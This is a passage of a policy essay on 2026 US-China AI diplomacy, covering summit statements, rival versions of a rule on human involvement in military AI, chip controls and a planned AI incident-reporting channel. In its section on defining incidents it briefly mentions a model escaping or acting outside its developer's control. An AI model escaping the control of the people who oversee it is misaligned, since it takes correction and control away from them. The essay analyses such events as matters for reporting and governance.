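Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. In the Chinese version, Trump lists superintelligence with farm products and energy as an area for more cooperation, which could mean commerce as easily as safety. Neither version describes an agreement on AI.

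The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a short BigGo Finance news summary that does not identify who used the phrase or what the guardrails are. It also reports that the leaders did not go into a definition of superintelligence. Xinhua's accounts contain nothing like the phrase, so it is too weak a basis for believing that the two countries adopted safety rules.

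Bessent is the source for the other claim. On the day after the meeting he told the television channel CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the rule from the same interview:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
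- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These are very different rules. Suppose an army orders a large attack and sends drones that choose their own targets. The army has complied with the last version because a person launched the operation, but it breaks the first each time a drone selects a target. Warships already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. The first version seems to forbid those guns, and the other two probably don't. "Involved" is also a weak requirement, since an officer who approves a list of targets in seconds is involved in the decision.

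The Shenzhen understanding covers much more than the Lima statement, but there is much less public evidence that both governments agreed to it. In 2024 both governments published the same narrow rule about nuclear weapons. In 2026 Bessent, an American minister, described a broad rule in an interview, while the Chinese accounts mention only human control of AI in general. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, as it is close to things Chinese officials often say. But Beijing has not publicly committed to it, and by 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

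### New chip controls in the same week

On Monday 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again. According to AsiaOne, the new measures also cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power from chips they are barred from importing. This had been one of the largest gaps in the controls, since a company in Beijing can train a model in a Malaysian data centre almost as easily as in one at home.

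Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, but that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while China tried to build its own. He argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. In the same interview, he insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition.

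Washington had its own reasons to look strict when it introduced the new controls, so their timing may not have been a deliberate signal to Beijing. Spying allegations about an associate of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had become a scandal, and Huang resigned. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. Bessent had also disagreed openly with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about chip restrictions, so the government may not have been coordinating its chip policy with its diplomacy.

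China did not cancel the summit or, as far as is publicly known, withdraw from the dialogue. In 2024 it had suspended nuclear talks over arms sales to Taiwan, so its restraint this time suggests it wanted the new arrangement to survive. But the wider truce now runs only until 10 January 2027, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the chip controls among the things that could end it.

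### Has the Dialogue met, and has anyone used the channel?

As of 5 December 2026, there is no public record of a separate session of the SI Dialogue. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred him to the department in charge without naming it, according to the *Beijing Daily*. On 24 November the magazine Caixin published an article by the legal scholar Abiri about what the dialogue should discuss next, with a photo caption that still listed the next session as due that month.

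The leaders discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen, but they also covered Taiwan, Iran, tariffs and soybeans in the same hour, which left no time to compare testing methods. The Korea Times wrote in September that "the next exchange" probably referred to this meeting, so the governments could argue that they kept their promise.

On 10 November Bessent was still describing the channel as something the two countries were setting up, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). No one has reported a message passing through it, though governments might keep such a message secret. Neither government has announced that the channel is open or named the offices at each end.

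During Xi's previous state visit to Washington, in September 2015, he and President Obama agreed not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, and to set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime with its own hotline. The ministers first met within ten weeks. The 2026 dialogue has now had slightly longer than that and has not yet met. The prompt start in 2015 did not guarantee that the agreement would be kept, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

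### What would count as an incident?

Neither government has publicly defined which incidents are serious enough to report. Berkowitz noted the lack of a definition the day after the White House announced the channel.

Chinese negotiators seem to know that the lack of specifics is a problem. Early in October *Yuyuan Tantian*, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved and published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article on the plans for November. In it, a Chinese participant in the negotiations explains that there was too little time in September for specifics. The first task would be to agree what makes a risk "major" and when a model is seriously out of control. The article then lists what the two countries would need to settle for the reporting channel: which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a country fails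 to report.

Those questions are difficult even for events that have already happened. An American official could call the July break-in at Hugging Face a domestic crime or, because Chinese developers also share their models there, an incident with foreign victims. A rule about loss of control would cover the breach that made OpenAI stop training in September, but a rule about damage would not if the breach harmed nothing outside the company. A criminal who uses a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital raises a different difficulty, because the model does what its user wants and its developer may know nothing about the attack.

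The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, adopted five months after the explosion at Chernobyl, shows how governments can write such a rule. It applies to accidents at listed kinds of facility if they release radioactive material that could cross a border and affect safety in another country. The United States and China both belong to it. A similar test for AI might cover any event in which a system acts outside its developer's control, or does serious damage, in a way that could affect the other country.

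The comparison also shows the main weakness of a line for AI incidents. The world learned of Chernobyl because workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days after the explosion, before Moscow admitted anything. If a government hides an AI accident, outsiders may have no similar way to detect it. The government also has more to lose by reporting one, because a rival could learn from a description of how a model escaped something about what the model can do and how badly its owners guarded it.

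Even a well-designed hotline works only if both governments answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and Beijing refused. China has often withheld communication when it is angry, whereas American officials think communication is most useful at those times.

### Why 2026?

Three developments could explain why the two governments took up AI again after more than two years: the summer's security incidents, their bargaining over trade, and the long effort by scholars and former officials to get them talking.

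The timing and content of the agreement are what one would expect after a summer of AI incidents. The break-in at Hugging Face came two months before the Washington summit, and prominent people in technology and politics then spent weeks demanding stricter rules, according to the ChinaTechNews article *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments chose to set up a communication line for incidents, and *Yuyuan Tantian* gives a model's escape as an example of what both countries would need to hear about at once.

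Yet Trump was not obviously frightened. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that he had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. The summer's accidents cannot have started the contacts, which had begun by the spring, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Bessent might lead official discussions on AI. The accidents probably gave the two governments something specific to discuss and made the talks easier to defend at home.

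Trade does more to explain why the two governments met than why they discussed AI. The two presidents had planned as many as four meetings for 2026, and each needed results to announce. An AI channel suited them because it sounds important, costs almost nothing and doesn't upset farmers or chipmakers. On China's list, it appears between drug enforcement and two pandas for the Atlanta zoo. Beijing's control of rare earths had also made Washington careful about provoking it, and the resulting truce gave officials a reason to keep meeting. But negotiators who wanted an easy success could have picked many other subjects, so someone must have thought AI incidents deserved their own item.

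American and Chinese experts discussed AI in nuclear command in unofficial dialogues, such as the one between Brookings and Tsinghua University, long before the Lima statement. In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues proposed rules for reporting incidents. When *Yuyuan Tantian* described the official agenda, it interviewed a leading participant in the unofficial talks. That is some evidence that officials and scholars were drawing on the same ideas, though similar proposals can have separate origins. The two governments already have several hotlines, for example, and could have proposed another without the scholars' help.

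The three explanations are compatible. Trade brought the officials together, scholars had prepared some of what they could say about AI, and the incidents made the subject urgent. Trade seems to have been indispensable in 2026. Scholars were already talking in 2025, when the two governments held no AI talks, and the incidents alone would not have brought Bessent and He Lifeng together. Chinese progress probably also helped. Bessent's complaint about Chinese models in cyberattacks shows that American officials now see a danger in Chinese AI, and a warning from Beijing matters more to them than it did when Chinese models were weak.

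No public evidence links the Cambridge group's work to any of these decisions. The official texts cite no research, and the agreement does not follow the 2020 paper's recommendations, which were mostly about translation, conferences and exchanges between scholars. The paper's argument that countries can agree on a practice without agreeing on values describes the incident channel well, but diplomats made such agreements long before anyone applied Sunstein's term to AI.

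There are some indirect connections. Yi Zeng, a co-author of the 2020 paper, spoke at the Security Council's first debate on AI in July 2023 and called for human control of AI-enabled weapons. Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-author Loke worked on one of the 2025 papers about subjects for cooperation. They belong to the network of experts whose ideas the governments could draw on. Showing that they influenced the governments would require firmer evidence, such as a negotiator's recollection or an internal memo that used their work. If such evidence exists, it will probably take years to emerge.

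### Race talk and cooperation in the same month

In September 2026 Trump wrote that whoever wins AI wins, and in the same month he agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel. At that summit Xi said that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, according to *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (People's Daily, 2026). A leader can therefore believe firmly in the race and still sign agreements with his rival, so if the critics mean that race talk rules out cooperation, they are wrong.

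The earlier record supports the same conclusion. American talk of a race was loud throughout, but the two governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, met in Geneva, stopped meeting, and started again. Because the rhetoric hardly varied, it cannot explain these changes. The change of president, the state of the trade dispute and the summer's accidents explain them better.

Trump's own remarks support a narrower version of the claim. The Straits Times reports that at the September summit he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He was citing the race as his reason for refusing one kind of cooperation while accepting another. Critics of race rhetoric seldom get such a direct statement, though he may have had other reasons, such as a general dislike of regulation.

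What he accepted and what he refused differ mainly in cost. Someone determined to win the race could have signed everything that the two countries have agreed since 2022:

| Agreement | What it asks of each country |
|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Recognition that advanced AI is dangerous |
| Lima statement, 2024 | Not handing nuclear decisions to a machine, which neither had said it wanted to do |
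| SI Dialogue, 2026 | Officials' time |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Some embarrassment, if there is ever an incident to report |
| Human involvement in military decisions, 2026 | Unclear, since no text exists |

None of these would delay a model at all, and no summit has considered a proposal for a limit that would. Arms-race rhetoric may be part of the reason, but rivals would find such limits hard to accept even without it.

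Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The September promise would become a working arrangement if the two governments set a date for the dialogue and published a definition of a reportable incident. Trump could agree to both and still talk about winning. He would find it much harder to accept an agreed delay for models that fail a safety test.
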